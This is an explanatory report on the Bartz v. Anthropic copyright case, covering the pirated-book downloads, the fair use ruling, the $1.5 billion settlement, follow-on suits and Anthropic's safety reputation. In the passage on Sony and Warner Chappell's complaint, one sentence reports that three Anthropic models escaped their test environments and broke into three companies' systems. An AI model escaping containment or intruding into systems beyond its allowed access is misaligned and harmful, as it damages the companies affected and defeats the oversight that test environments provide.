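# Bartz v. Anthropic and Anthropic's reputation as a safety-focused AI lab

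## Anthropic's public identity, the pirated books and the settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* was a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, over books it had collected. Between early 2021 and July 2022, the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. Three authors sued in August 2024, and a federal judge ruled partly for each side in June 2025. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the owners of the copied works.

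Anthropic presents itself as the AI company that puts safety first, and it has written a duty to the public into its legal form. The case also raised the question of whether a company can make that claim after downloading books for its library from pirate sites.

### What Anthropic promised

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. An earlier charter, from 2021, also used the word "responsibly", but its stated aim was AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".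 Willison (2026) found both versions among documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware.

The founders saw no conflict between this purpose and making money. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

PBC status obliges Anthropic to do less than the name suggests. According to its registration statement, the company must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose. Authors whose books it copied would seem to belong in the second group. But the duty to balance these interests does not specify how much weight each gets, and it does not make the directors accountable to the authors. Anthropic acknowledged in *The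 Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public's interests without making them directly accountable to the public. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. A PBC must obey copyright law like any other company, and the authors sought their remedy under the Copyright Act, not the company's charter.

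Anthropic also regarded PBC status as insufficient, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, recently became a trustee. The Trust's special class of stock has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. However, the seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

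The piracy should not be seen as a failure of the Trust. Anthropic designed the Trust for extreme events, such as a decision about whether to release a dangerous model, and did not expect it to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, which presumably includes buying books. The downloading was also over by 2023, when the Trust's predecessor, a committee that Anthropic wrote into its investment documents in 2021, was due to elect its first director. However, Anthropic still had the files when the trustees took up their role.

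### What Anthropic did

The fullest public record of the downloads is the *Order on Fair Use* that Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 23 June 2025. Alsup wrote it before any trial and, as the procedure required, accepted the authors' version of the facts about the pirated copies. The chronology below is therefore a judge's reading of emails, testimony and expert reports, and no jury ever tested it. In its motion, Anthropic argued that the downloads were justified and did not deny making them.

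Within weeks of the company's founding, in January or February 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books that he knew to be pirated. In June 2021 Mann took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library, which is a website that offers copyrighted books free without permission. In July 2022 Anthropic added at least two million copies from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Alsup wrote that the company knew these were pirated too. The totals count copies, not titles, and include many duplicates, such as five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*.

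Judge Alsup found that Anthropic could have bought the books from many places but, in his words, "preferred to steal them" to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic put the files into what the court called its central library, a permanent store of books for training and other uses. Engineers trained large language models, the systems that underlie Claude, on different selections from the library and compared the results of using more, fewer or different books. Whether any of the pirated books went into a model that Anthropic released is a separate dispute. The company came to believe that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model. Over the same period, it became "not so gung ho about" training on the pirated ones "for legal reasons".

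Anthropic kept the pirated books even after it grew cautious about training on them. Staff planned to "store everything forever" and saw no compelling reason to delete a book, even one they had decided never to train on again. This is the hardest part of the record to attribute to a new company's haste, because by then Anthropic had other options, including deleting the files.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and tasked him with obtaining "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. That spring Turvey sent what Alsup described as "an email or two" to major publishers about licensing their books for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another large technology company soon signed one with a major publisher.

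Turvey's team went to book distributors and retailers instead. Under the buy-and-scan programme, known internally as Project Panama, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Anthropic eventually bought copies of every book at issue in the lawsuit, including those it had already taken from the pirate sites.

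### The split ruling of June 2025

Bartz, a thriller writer, sued with the non-fiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson. They alleged that Anthropic had pirated their books for its library and copied them again to train its models. They did not allege that Claude had ever given users an infringing copy of their work, and Alsup noted more than once that the case would have been different if they had.

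Anthropic asked early for summary judgment on a single issue, fair use. Summary judgment is a judge's ruling before trial on points where the facts are not in real dispute. Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. A judge weighs four factors to decide whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the copier took, and the effect on the market for it.

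The outcome depended on how many uses Anthropic had made of the books. Anthropic argued that there was only one, training language models, so if training was fair use, the downloads that fed it were fair too. The authors argued that there were at least two, because building a vast permanent library is different from training a particular model on part of it. Alsup agreed with the authors. He then separated the library copies Anthropic had bought from those it had pirated, which left three sets of copies to judge.

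| | Copies used for training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Ruling | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use; trial ordered |

Anthropic won clearly on training. Alsup called the use "exceedingly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books. He compared the models to a reader who learns from books and then writes something new. The authors objected that Claude would flood the market with competing works. Alsup replied that this was like complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well, since copyright law does not protect authors from competition.

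Scanning the purchased books was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each print copy and destroyed it while making the digital one, so the number of copies did not increase, and there was no evidence that it had shared the scans outside the company.

Alsup found that all four fair use factors weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic could have bought these books, and later did. Each pirated copy displaced a sale, "copy for copy". The company also kept the files whether or not it trained on them, which made it hard to argue that they were for training. Alsup quoted Anthropic's own side, which had said at the hearing, "You can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose". He also doubted that a later fair use could ever justify pirating a book that could have been bought. But he did not rest the decision on that broader rule, so the ruling leaves open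 what would have happened if Anthropic had pirated the books, trained on them and deleted them at once.

The ruling's discussion of bad faith matters more for Anthropic's reputation than for the law. For the purposes of its motion, Anthropic accepted that it had acted in bad faith when it pirated the books, but argued that this should not affect fair use. Alsup agreed that bad faith was not the basis of the decision, but added that it would matter later if the case reached the question of whether the infringement was wilful.

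Alsup granted Anthropic summary judgment on the training and the scanning, but denied it on the pirated library copies and set a trial on those copies and the resulting damages. He wrote that buying a book after stealing it would not clear Anthropic of liability, though it might reduce the damages. The authors had not asked for summary judgment, which would have required Alsup to read the evidence in Anthropic's favour. He rejected Anthropic's fair use defence for the pirated library at this stage on the authors' version of the facts. The trial never took place, so no jury found the company liable or set damages.

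### Settlement and payment

In July 2025 Alsup certified the case as a class action, a lawsuit in which a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. This greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. Statutory damages, which the law sets per infringed work, range from $750 to as much as $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 works that the class eventually covered, the total would be between about $362 million and about $72 billion.

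Anthropic asked the federal appeals court to review the certification, but the two sides agreed on settlement terms in August 2025, before that court ruled. They made the settlement public in September, and Alsup gave it preliminary approval on 25 September (Gocher, *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*). Anthropic admitted no liability.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion and gets none of it back if some owners fail to claim. That comes to about $3,000 a work before costs and fees, or four times the $750 minimum. Anthropic must also destroy its pirated copies of the class members' works. In return, the owners give up their claims over copying and training up to 25 August 2025. They keep any claims about what Claude produces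 or about Anthropic's later conduct, so the settlement is not a licence for future use.

The settlement covers 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million copies, because the copies included duplicates and the class was limited to certain books. A book had to come from LibGen or PiLiMi, have a standard commercial identifier, and have been registered by its owner with the US Copyright Office within set time limits. An owner whose book Anthropic took only from Books3 receives nothing from the settlement and gives up no claims.

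Alsup has since retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín granted the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, a very high rate for a class action. Valid requests to leave the settlement covered only 1,802 works. Some objectors thought the payments were too small. Martínez-Olguín responded by citing the risks of a trial. Alsup had earlier found that the authors had "a strong case on the downloading" but that success was not assured. Other objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín held that these demands went beyond what the settlement could provide. Justin Nelson, a lawyer for the authors, called the result "the largest known copyright recovery in history" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated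 books* (2026).

The awards are going out in stages because Anthropic is paying the settlement in stages. *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that the authors' lawyers put the first payment at about $2,203.56 per work, with Anthropic still to pay another $450 million plus interest. The administrators wrote on the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website that they expected to send this first round, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November 2026. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 28 November that the payments had begun to arrive.

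Anthropic's instalments were to run until September 2027, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026). But the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, which made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic has to finish paying for the pirated books before the end of December 2026.

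## The charge that the piracy contradicts Anthropic's safety claims

The authors attacked Anthropic's claim to be responsible before the public knew how many books it had downloaded; the evidence that came out in 2025 concerned more than seven million copies. In December 2024, Bartz, Graeber and Johnson's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleged that Anthropic had always "cloaked itself in the rhetoric of 'AI safety' and 'responsibility'", and that its actions had "made a mockery of its lofty goals". It quoted Amodei telling *Time* magazine that Anthropic was "a company that's focused on public benefit", and argued that downloading hundreds of thousands of books from a source known to be illegal was consistent with neither the public benefit nor "core human values".

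Plaintiffs have a financial interest in making this charge. The law allows far higher damages for wilful infringement, so they benefit from portraying Anthropic as knowing and deceitful. The music publishers who sued later also sell licences to AI companies and would like Anthropic to become a customer. Trade bodies for authors and publishers have a similar interest, because their members would earn the fees. These interests don't make the charge false, but they are a reason to distinguish what Anthropic's own people wrote and admitted from how opposing lawyers interpreted it.

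Critics tend to treat three accusations as one: that Anthropic was hypocritical, that its leaders knew the sources were illegal, and that it hid what it had done. There is much stronger evidence that the leaders knew than that the company hid it.

### Hypocrisy

The argument for hypocrisy starts from Anthropic's claim to develop AI responsibly and for the benefit of humanity. Authors are part of humanity, and collecting books to train a model is part of developing it. Anthropic took the authors' books without asking or paying, when it could have bought them, so it acted irresponsibly towards some of the people it claims to serve.

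Anthropic's own documents support the authors' charge. Its 2021 charter named the cultural improvement of humanity as one of its aims, and people who write books are arguably as much a part of culture as any group. Mann downloaded Books3 and LibGen that same year.

The authors also alleged that Anthropic's success came from the piracy. They argued that a model's quality depends on the quality of its training text, and that books supply a great deal of long, well-written text. Without their works, they said, Anthropic "would not have a commercial product". If that is right, the contradiction is more serious than a lapse by one department, because the founders had tied leadership on safety to leadership in technology. A company that owed its technical position to pirated books would also owe them its influence over AI safety.

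But Anthropic disputes the facts behind this step. Concord Music Group, Universal Music and ABKCO (2026), music publishers who sued Anthropic in January, acknowledged in their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that the company denies training any commercial Claude model on the books from LibGen and PiLiMi. The denial they describe does not mention Books3. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music (2026), who filed a complaint with the same title in August, allege that the denial depends on a narrow definition of training. They say Anthropic trained a non-commercial model on text from the pirated books, then used such a model to write training data for at least one commercial Claude model and to give feedback to at least one. If they can prove this, the denial will be accurate only in the sense that no commercial model was trained directly on the books.

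The authors overstated parts of their case. They alleged that Anthropic had not even bought the books, but it eventually bought print copies of every book at issue. They also accused Anthropic of trying "to steal the fire of Prometheus", a comparison that favours the company, because in the myth Prometheus himself steals the fire for humanity's benefit.

A more serious problem is that the authors treated "safety" and "responsibility" as one claim. AI safety, in the sense that matters most to Anthropic, means preventing AI systems from causing harm, especially catastrophic harm. A company could do that well and still treat authors badly. The piracy is much harder to reconcile with a claim to develop AI responsibly, because obtaining training data is part of developing AI.

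### What Anthropic's leaders knew

Critics who argue that Anthropic's leaders knew they were using pirate sites can mostly quote the company's own people. Whether the leaders knew is a question of fact, though people can disagree about what an AI company owes to authors.

Concord and the other publishers allege that Mann discussed LibGen with Amodei, co-founder Jared Kaplan (now chief science officer) and other senior staff before downloading it in June 2021. They allege that Amodei had described LibGen as "sketchy", and that what they call Anthropic's own Archive Team had deemed it a "blatant violation of copyright". They cite Mann's August 2025 deposition in the authors' case for both remarks.

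The attribution of "sketchy" to Amodei rests on how opposing lawyers read another man's testimony. In August 2026 Sony and Warner Chappell attributed a stronger version, "sketchy AF", to Mann, and cited a different court filing. The same law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, represents both groups of publishers. Amodei and Mann may each have used the word.

The messages about PiLiMi, a copy of another shadow library called Z-Library, are better sourced because Alsup quoted them in a July 2025 ruling. When Mann found that PiLiMi was ready to download, he sent colleagues the link with the message "just in time!" An employee replied, "zlibrary my beloved". The reply was a joke rather than a considered view of copyright law, but it shows that at least one employee already knew the site and liked it. Sony and Warner Chappell also cite stronger evidence, a document from the authors' case that describes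 the source as "a popular (and illegal) library".

Other details in their complaint suggest that the work was routine. Mann allegedly posted a screenshot of the LibGen download on the company's internal Slack. The collection was so large that it might fill his storage, so he wrote a program, which he called "a cute little libgen babysitter", to pause the download if space ran out.

Concord and the other publishers, again citing Mann's deposition, also allege that he downloaded part of LibGen while he worked at OpenAI and discussed it there with Amodei and Tom Brown, another future co-founder of Anthropic. If so, it is difficult to attribute the 2021 decision to a new company's inexperience, because the people who made it had faced the same choice before.

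Mann's own admission is the strongest evidence about Amodei. The publishers sued Mann personally, and in his answer to the lawsuit, as Sony and Warner Chappell quote it, he admitted that he had discussed acquiring the LibGen data with Amodei and other colleagues, and that "Dr. Amodei approved". They add that company policy required Amodei's approval for new datasets. Mann, a co-founder and a defendant in the same case, had no obvious reason to help the publishers.

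A person can know that a site is illegal and still believe that their own use of it is legal. Anthropic argued in court that fair use justified the downloads, and someone at the company could have believed that in 2021. Mann testified that he had discussed the legality of torrenting LibGen with Anthropic's lawyers, but he would not say whether it was "exactly lawful or not". This could suggest that he took the law seriously or that he knew there was a problem.

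The distinction matters for damages, because wilfulness depends on whether the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was infringing, and no jury has decided that. It matters less for Anthropic's reputation. Whatever courts decide about fair use, a company that calls itself responsible knew it was taking books from people who had no right to give them away, and its chief executive approved the LibGen download.

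### Concealment

The accusation that Anthropic hid the piracy has weaker support. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson alleged in 2024 that the company had taken "multiple steps to hide the full extent of its copyright theft". The music publishers later made a more specific allegation.

Concord, Universal and ABKCO had already sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of 499 songs. During discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, Anthropic allegedly concealed that it had torrented millions of books, including songbooks that contained the publishers' music. The publishers wrote that they learned of this only from Alsup's July 2025 ruling, although his June order had already described the downloads from LibGen and PiLiMi. They asked to add a piracy claim to their existing case. Anthropic opposed the request, arguing that the torrenting was unrelated and that the new claim would "fundamentally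 transform" the lawsuit. The publishers say Anthropic never denied torrenting their works.

Judge Eumi Lee refused the request in October 2025. She said at the hearing that the publishers had not investigated the downloading diligently enough, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025). Miller (2025) quoted her in *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers* as saying, "I don't see any diligence".

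If the publishers could have discovered the torrenting by looking harder, Anthropic's silence did less to keep them from finding out than they claim. But Lee was deciding whether the publishers had acted promptly enough to change their complaint, not whether Anthropic had fully answered their requests for evidence. Settling the latter would require knowing what the publishers asked for and what Anthropic replied.

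Plaintiffs also have a legal reason to allege concealment. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, and the last downloads took place in July 2022. Anyone who sued over them in 2026 had to explain the delay, and the best explanation is that the infringement was hidden.

Sony and Warner Chappell go further and allege that Anthropic strips authors' names and copyright notices out of its training text partly to conceal its infringement. Their own description suggests a more ordinary motive. They write that Anthropic removes repetitive passages it regards as "garbage", and a company might well want to do that whether or not it had anything to hide.

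The clearest evidence of secrecy is a planning document for Project Panama, made public in January 2026, which shows that Anthropic did not want outsiders to know about its programme of buying and scanning books. Alsup ruled that the scanning was fair use, so the secrecy did not hide any infringement that he found. Anthropic seems to have been concerned about appearances. Few companies would want to be known for destroying millions of books, especially one that hoped to be seen as developing AI carefully on humanity's behalf. Fear of a lawsuit may also have played a part, since no court had ruled on the practice when Anthropic planned it.

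The document supports the critics' case less than they might like. It shows that Anthropic cared how its treatment of books would look and kept quiet about the programme instead of publicly making a case for it, but not that Anthropic hid the piracy.

### How later plaintiffs reused the charge

In 2026, after the settlement, music publishers and authors filed at least three more suits over the same downloads. Each named Amodei and Mann as defendants alongside the company.

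The plaintiffs in these suits drew on the same evidence and often used the same words, so the suits are not independent assessments of Anthropic's character. One law firm represents both groups of music publishers. The authors who sued in June repeated phrases from earlier complaints, calling Anthropic an "AI colossus" and alleging that it hid "the full extent of its copyright theft". Most of the evidence in all three suits came from the original authors' case.

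#### Concord and Universal

Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) described the January suit as a way for the publishers to bring the piracy claim they had been unable to add to their first case. In the suit's second paragraph, the publishers wrote that Anthropic "misleadingly claims to be an AI 'safety and research' company" when it had built its business on piracy. They listed 714 songs that they say were in the torrented books and 20,517 that they say Anthropic used to train newer models.

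The publishers also allege that Anthropic distributed pirated books to the public while it was downloading them, a claim that Alsup's fair use ruling did not settle. Anthropic used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that breaks a file into pieces, and a user who has downloaded a piece normally starts passing it to others at once. The publishers allege that other users probably shared each work thousands of times. For a company that claims to act responsibly, this would be worse than keeping a private library, because Anthropic would have helped to supply other pirates.

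Anthropic responded in August 2026 by moving to dismiss part of the case. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reported that the company challenged the claim that Claude reproduces lyrics, arguing that the complaint "lacks even a single example" of this. It also challenged the claim about removing copyright notices. Anthropic contests the torrenting and training claims but did not ask the judge to dismiss them at that stage.

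Amodei argued in his own motion that the publishers had alleged "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself". His lawyers said the allegations amounted at most to contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe, and he did not ask the judge to dismiss that claim. The publishers answered that a chief executive who authorises or directs copying is directly liable for it, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting claim* (2026). The dispute is over which legal category the allegations fit, and its outcome does not depend on whether Amodei approved the downloads, so winning it would do little for his reputation.

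Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported that in early November 2026 the judge dismissed claims against both Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. The motions covered only part of the case, so the ruling should not be read as a rejection of the piracy claim against Anthropic.

#### The authors who left the settlement

In June 2026 a group of authors led by Tom Shakespeare, a British sociologist, brought a suit that now has 102 plaintiffs, including Atari co-founder Nolan Bushnell and the novelist Laura Esquivel. Their *Complaint for Damages Based on Copyright Infringement* (2026) begins with the moral charge. They point out that "Anthropic" derives from the Greek word for human, then accuse the company of treating human creators' books as "free inputs" without consent, credit or compensation. They seek up to $150,000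 per work, fifty times what the settlement pays before costs and fees.

Anthropic has answered that a three-year time limit bars the claims of authors who opted out of the settlement, as Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reported. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026), it also argues that eight of the works were on the settlement's list, so their owners have already given up their claims. Its other argument, according to the same source, is that the authors describe what BitTorrent can do without showing what Anthropic did with it. This is a fair objection to the uploading claim, though the authors might reply that only Anthropic has the records that would show whether it uploaded anything.

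In October Anthropic asked Judge Casey Pitts to pause discovery on uploading, which would delay handing over those records, until he rules on its motions to dismiss. He is due to hear those motions on 17 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026), which also describes the request. Defendants often make such requests to save money, so this one is poor evidence of concealment. But the public may wait some time for an answer. Pitts has given the two sides until 30 June 2027 to gather facts and will not set a trial date before a conference in March 2028, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026).

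#### Sony and Warner Chappell

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic on 28 August 2026, after the settlement had won final approval, and used the settlement as part of the charge. They wrote that Anthropic "clearly considers that to be just the cost of doing business", arguing that its business still depends on copyright theft. This is a claim about what Anthropic's leaders think, and the publishers support it mainly by comparing the $1.5 billion settlement with a reported valuation of $2 trillion. The comparison shows that Anthropic could afford to pay, but not whether the company regrets what it did.

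They also try to connect the piracy with AI safety in the narrower sense. They accuse Anthropic of calling itself the "ethical AI company" while putting competitive advantage ahead of the law, and then list failings unrelated to books. In February 2026 the company dropped its 2023 commitment to stop training models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A researcher who resigned wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had escaped their test environments and broken into three companies' systems.

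The publishers use the list to suggest that Anthropic gives up its principles whenever they become expensive. The idea deserves consideration, but the publishers compiled the list to win a copyright case and left out anything that might count against that conclusion. Their copyright claims do not depend on the list.

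## Anthropic's own account and the case in its defence

Anthropic has commented on the case at every stage, usually to defend training AI models on books. It has said very little outside court about how it got the books, the subject of the claim that cost it $1.5 billion.

### Public statements and court filings

In October 2023, before the authors sued, Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that copying protected works to train AI was "quintessentially lawful" because the copying was only a step towards new outputs, according to Radio X's *Facing UMG Lawsuit, Anthropic Tells Copyright Office* (2023). The public did not yet know about the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, which came to light only through the authors' case, according to their lawyers in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025).

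When Alsup ruled in June 2025, Anthropic welcomed his finding that training was fair use. Its statement did not mention the pirated library, over which he had just ordered a trial.

In court Anthropic had to address the piracy. In July it asked for permission to appeal early so that the appeals court could decide whether judges should assess fair use by a company's "ultimate purpose", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks for Early Appeal of AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). If that purpose is to train a model, and training is fair use, then the steps towards it are arguably fair too, including downloading books from a pirate site. MediaPost's *Anthropic Presses For Fast Appeal In Copyright Fight* described the company's position as being that training was fair use whether Anthropic had bought the books or pirated them. This is the closest Anthropic has come to defending the piracy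 on its merits, but the argument would excuse almost any way of getting training data, at least under copyright law.

In other filings that summer, Anthropic warned both Alsup and the appeals court that the potential damages were a "death knell" that would force it into an unfair settlement, according to Mondaq's *Why Anthropic's Copyright Settlement Changes the Rules for AI Training*. It wrote that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) put the possible damages at as much as $1 trillion. That is the top rate for wilful infringement applied to roughly seven million books, so the potential damages depended partly on what Anthropic's people knew when they downloaded the books.

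When the parties announced the settlement in September 2025, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, gave Fortune a statement, which is printed in full in *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (Nolan, 2025). Sridhar began with the fair use ruling, then said the settlement would resolve the authors' "remaining legacy claims", and ended by saying that Anthropic remained "committed to developing safe AI systems". Although "legacy" suggests the matter was in the past, Anthropic still had the pirated files and was only then agreeing to destroy them. Sridhar did not mention piracy. The remark about safety did not address the authors' allegations about the downloads, though it reminded the public that Anthropic wants to be a safety-focused company.

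Sridhar's statement on the final approval in July 2026 followed the same pattern. According to Outlook Business' *A US federal judge granted final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement*, Sridhar said that Anthropic had settled after a landmark ruling that training on books is fair use, "which remains the law today". That last claim is too strong, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before any appeals court could review it.

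Sridhar was also pleased that more than 91% of the authors and publishers covered had claimed their share, though the figure is the percentage of works claimed. It is also weak evidence of what the owners think of Anthropic, because those who neither filed a claim nor opted out gave up their legal claims and got nothing. Sridhar looked forward to "bringing this matter to a close", but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) noted that several appeals against the settlement followed.

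The company was blunter in court. Daniel Gilbert, a co-author of *Hacking World of Warcraft*, had left the settlement and sued in Massachusetts. In its answer, filed nine days after the final approval, Anthropic (2026) admitted downloading "certain books" from LibGen and PiLiMi but denied any infringement. It disputed that it had built, or meant to build, a central library containing Gilbert's book, and asked the court to declare that it owed him nothing. It also pleaded that any infringement was "innocent", which would let the court cut the damages to $200 a work. Lawyers often plead every available defence so as not to lose one, and Anthropic's may have done so here. But the claim of innocence is hard to reconcile with Alsup's account that Mann knew the LibGen copies were pirated.

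Anthropic does not apologise or concede fault in any of these statements and filings. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), neither Anthropic nor the authors concede the other side's position on whether Anthropic acted lawfully. Anthropic came closest to a concession when it accepted, for the purposes of the 2025 motion only, that it had pirated the books in bad faith.

Anthropic has an obvious legal reason for this silence. It still faces suits over the same downloads, and the plaintiffs would quote an apology against it. The settlement agreement limits how it can be used as evidence of liability, but a press statement would have no such protection. Still, Anthropic could have acknowledged that authors had reason to be angry without admitting that it broke the law, but it did not.

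### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic was more cautious about copyright in the registration statement it filed in October 2026, before its share offering, than in its earlier public comments. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the company as telling investors that the application of some copyright doctrines to AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved" by courts in the United States or elsewhere. Three months earlier, Sridhar had told the public that fair use "remains the law today". Both remarks are defensible if read narrowly, since Alsup's ruling stands and no higher court has confirmed it. But a company selling shares has a strong incentive to disclose its legal risks, so the filing is probably the better guide to what Anthropic's lawyers think.

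Anthropic also claims a good-faith belief in fair use in the document. The claim is a legal position as well as a description of Anthropic's state of mind, because good faith counts against a finding of wilfulness.

The same document lists harm to Amodei's reputation among the risks to investors, alongside the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The later suits that name Amodei as a defendant therefore bear directly on a business risk that Anthropic has identified.

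On the first page, Anthropic describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility". The authors who sued the company also linked the two.

### Whether the pirated books trained Claude

Anthropic denies part of the claim that it trained Claude on the books in the lawsuit, though its denial is narrower than some accounts of it suggest. Many reports treat the claim as settled. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic settles with authors and publishers for $1.5B in landmark copyright case* (2026), for example, described the class as authors and publishers whose works Anthropic had used to train Claude.

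In the settlement agreement of 5 September 2025, Anthropic represents that neither LibGen nor PiLiMi, nor any portion of either, was "in the training corpus of any of its commercially released large language models". Press reports worded this denial differently. The New York Times, quoted in Price (2025), *Media Roundup + Statements*, reported that Anthropic had not used "any pirated works" to build technologies it released. That wording is broader and would also cover Books3, which the agreement's denial does not mention. The Washington Post, quoted in Willison (2025), kept closer to the agreement and reported a denial about the specific digital copies of the books it covered.

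The distinction between a book and a copy of it removes much of the apparent conflict. Anthropic later bought and scanned the books at issue, so Claude could have learned from these authors' books, including Bartz's novels, without learning from the pirated copies. The distinction may also explain Anthropic's answer to Gilbert. Anthropic wrote that it had used his book to train language models, but did not specify which copy or which models.

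The fair use order does not contradict the denial either. In it, the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Anthropic trained various models, including the ones underlying Claude, on "data mixes" drawn from its library. The library held both pirated and purchased books, so this statement does not establish that a pirated copy went into a model that Anthropic sold.

On 11 August 2025, Alsup (2025) refused to pause the case and noted that Anthropic had used only some "subsets" of the pirated works for training but had kept them all. He asked which works it had used and why it had kept everything. The answers might have come out at trial, but the parties settled within weeks.

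No court has tested Anthropic's denial, and the company has an interest in being believed. But it made the denial in a signed agreement submitted to a federal judge, where a false statement could have serious consequences. The denial is probably accurate as written, though it does not rule out the indirect route that Sony and Warner Chappell allege, in which a model trained on the pirated books helped to train a commercial one.

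Anthropic first released Claude to the public in March 2023, and it remains unknown whether it trained any released version on Books3. The denial does not mention Books3, which may suggest that it did. But the omission could also be innocent, since the settlement covered only LibGen and PiLiMi and Anthropic had no need to make promises about a third source.

The denial also complicates Anthropic's legal defence. In its answer to Gilbert, the company argued that it acquired the book for the "sole purpose of transformative training". If it never used any of the LibGen or PiLiMi files to train a model it sold, it has to explain what they were for. Anthropic can reply that training experimental models is still training, and that it learned from the experiments how valuable books were. That may be true of the subsets it used, but it does not explain why the company kept the rest. If the pirated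 copies did not go into Claude, they look more like the general-purpose library that Alsup described.

### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's defenders can first point out that it won on training, the practice its business depends on. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in a similar case against Meta, as Debevoise's *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) recounts. Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the US Senate that both judges were right to find that training serves a highly transformative purpose, though Lee (2025) also acknowledged sharp disagreement over the wider question of fair use. On this view, Anthropic mostly used books lawfully but made one bad decision about where to get them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, similarly told Nolan that the settlement was "modest" and dealt with what Alsup thought was the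 "one egregiously wrongful thing" Anthropic had done.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks training on books is itself theft. It does little to answer the charge that Anthropic acted irresponsibly when it downloaded the books, because a lawful use does not make every way of obtaining them acceptable.

Anthropic can also point out that the last of the downloads took place in July 2022, before it had released Claude. A start-up with no product might cut corners that an established company would not.

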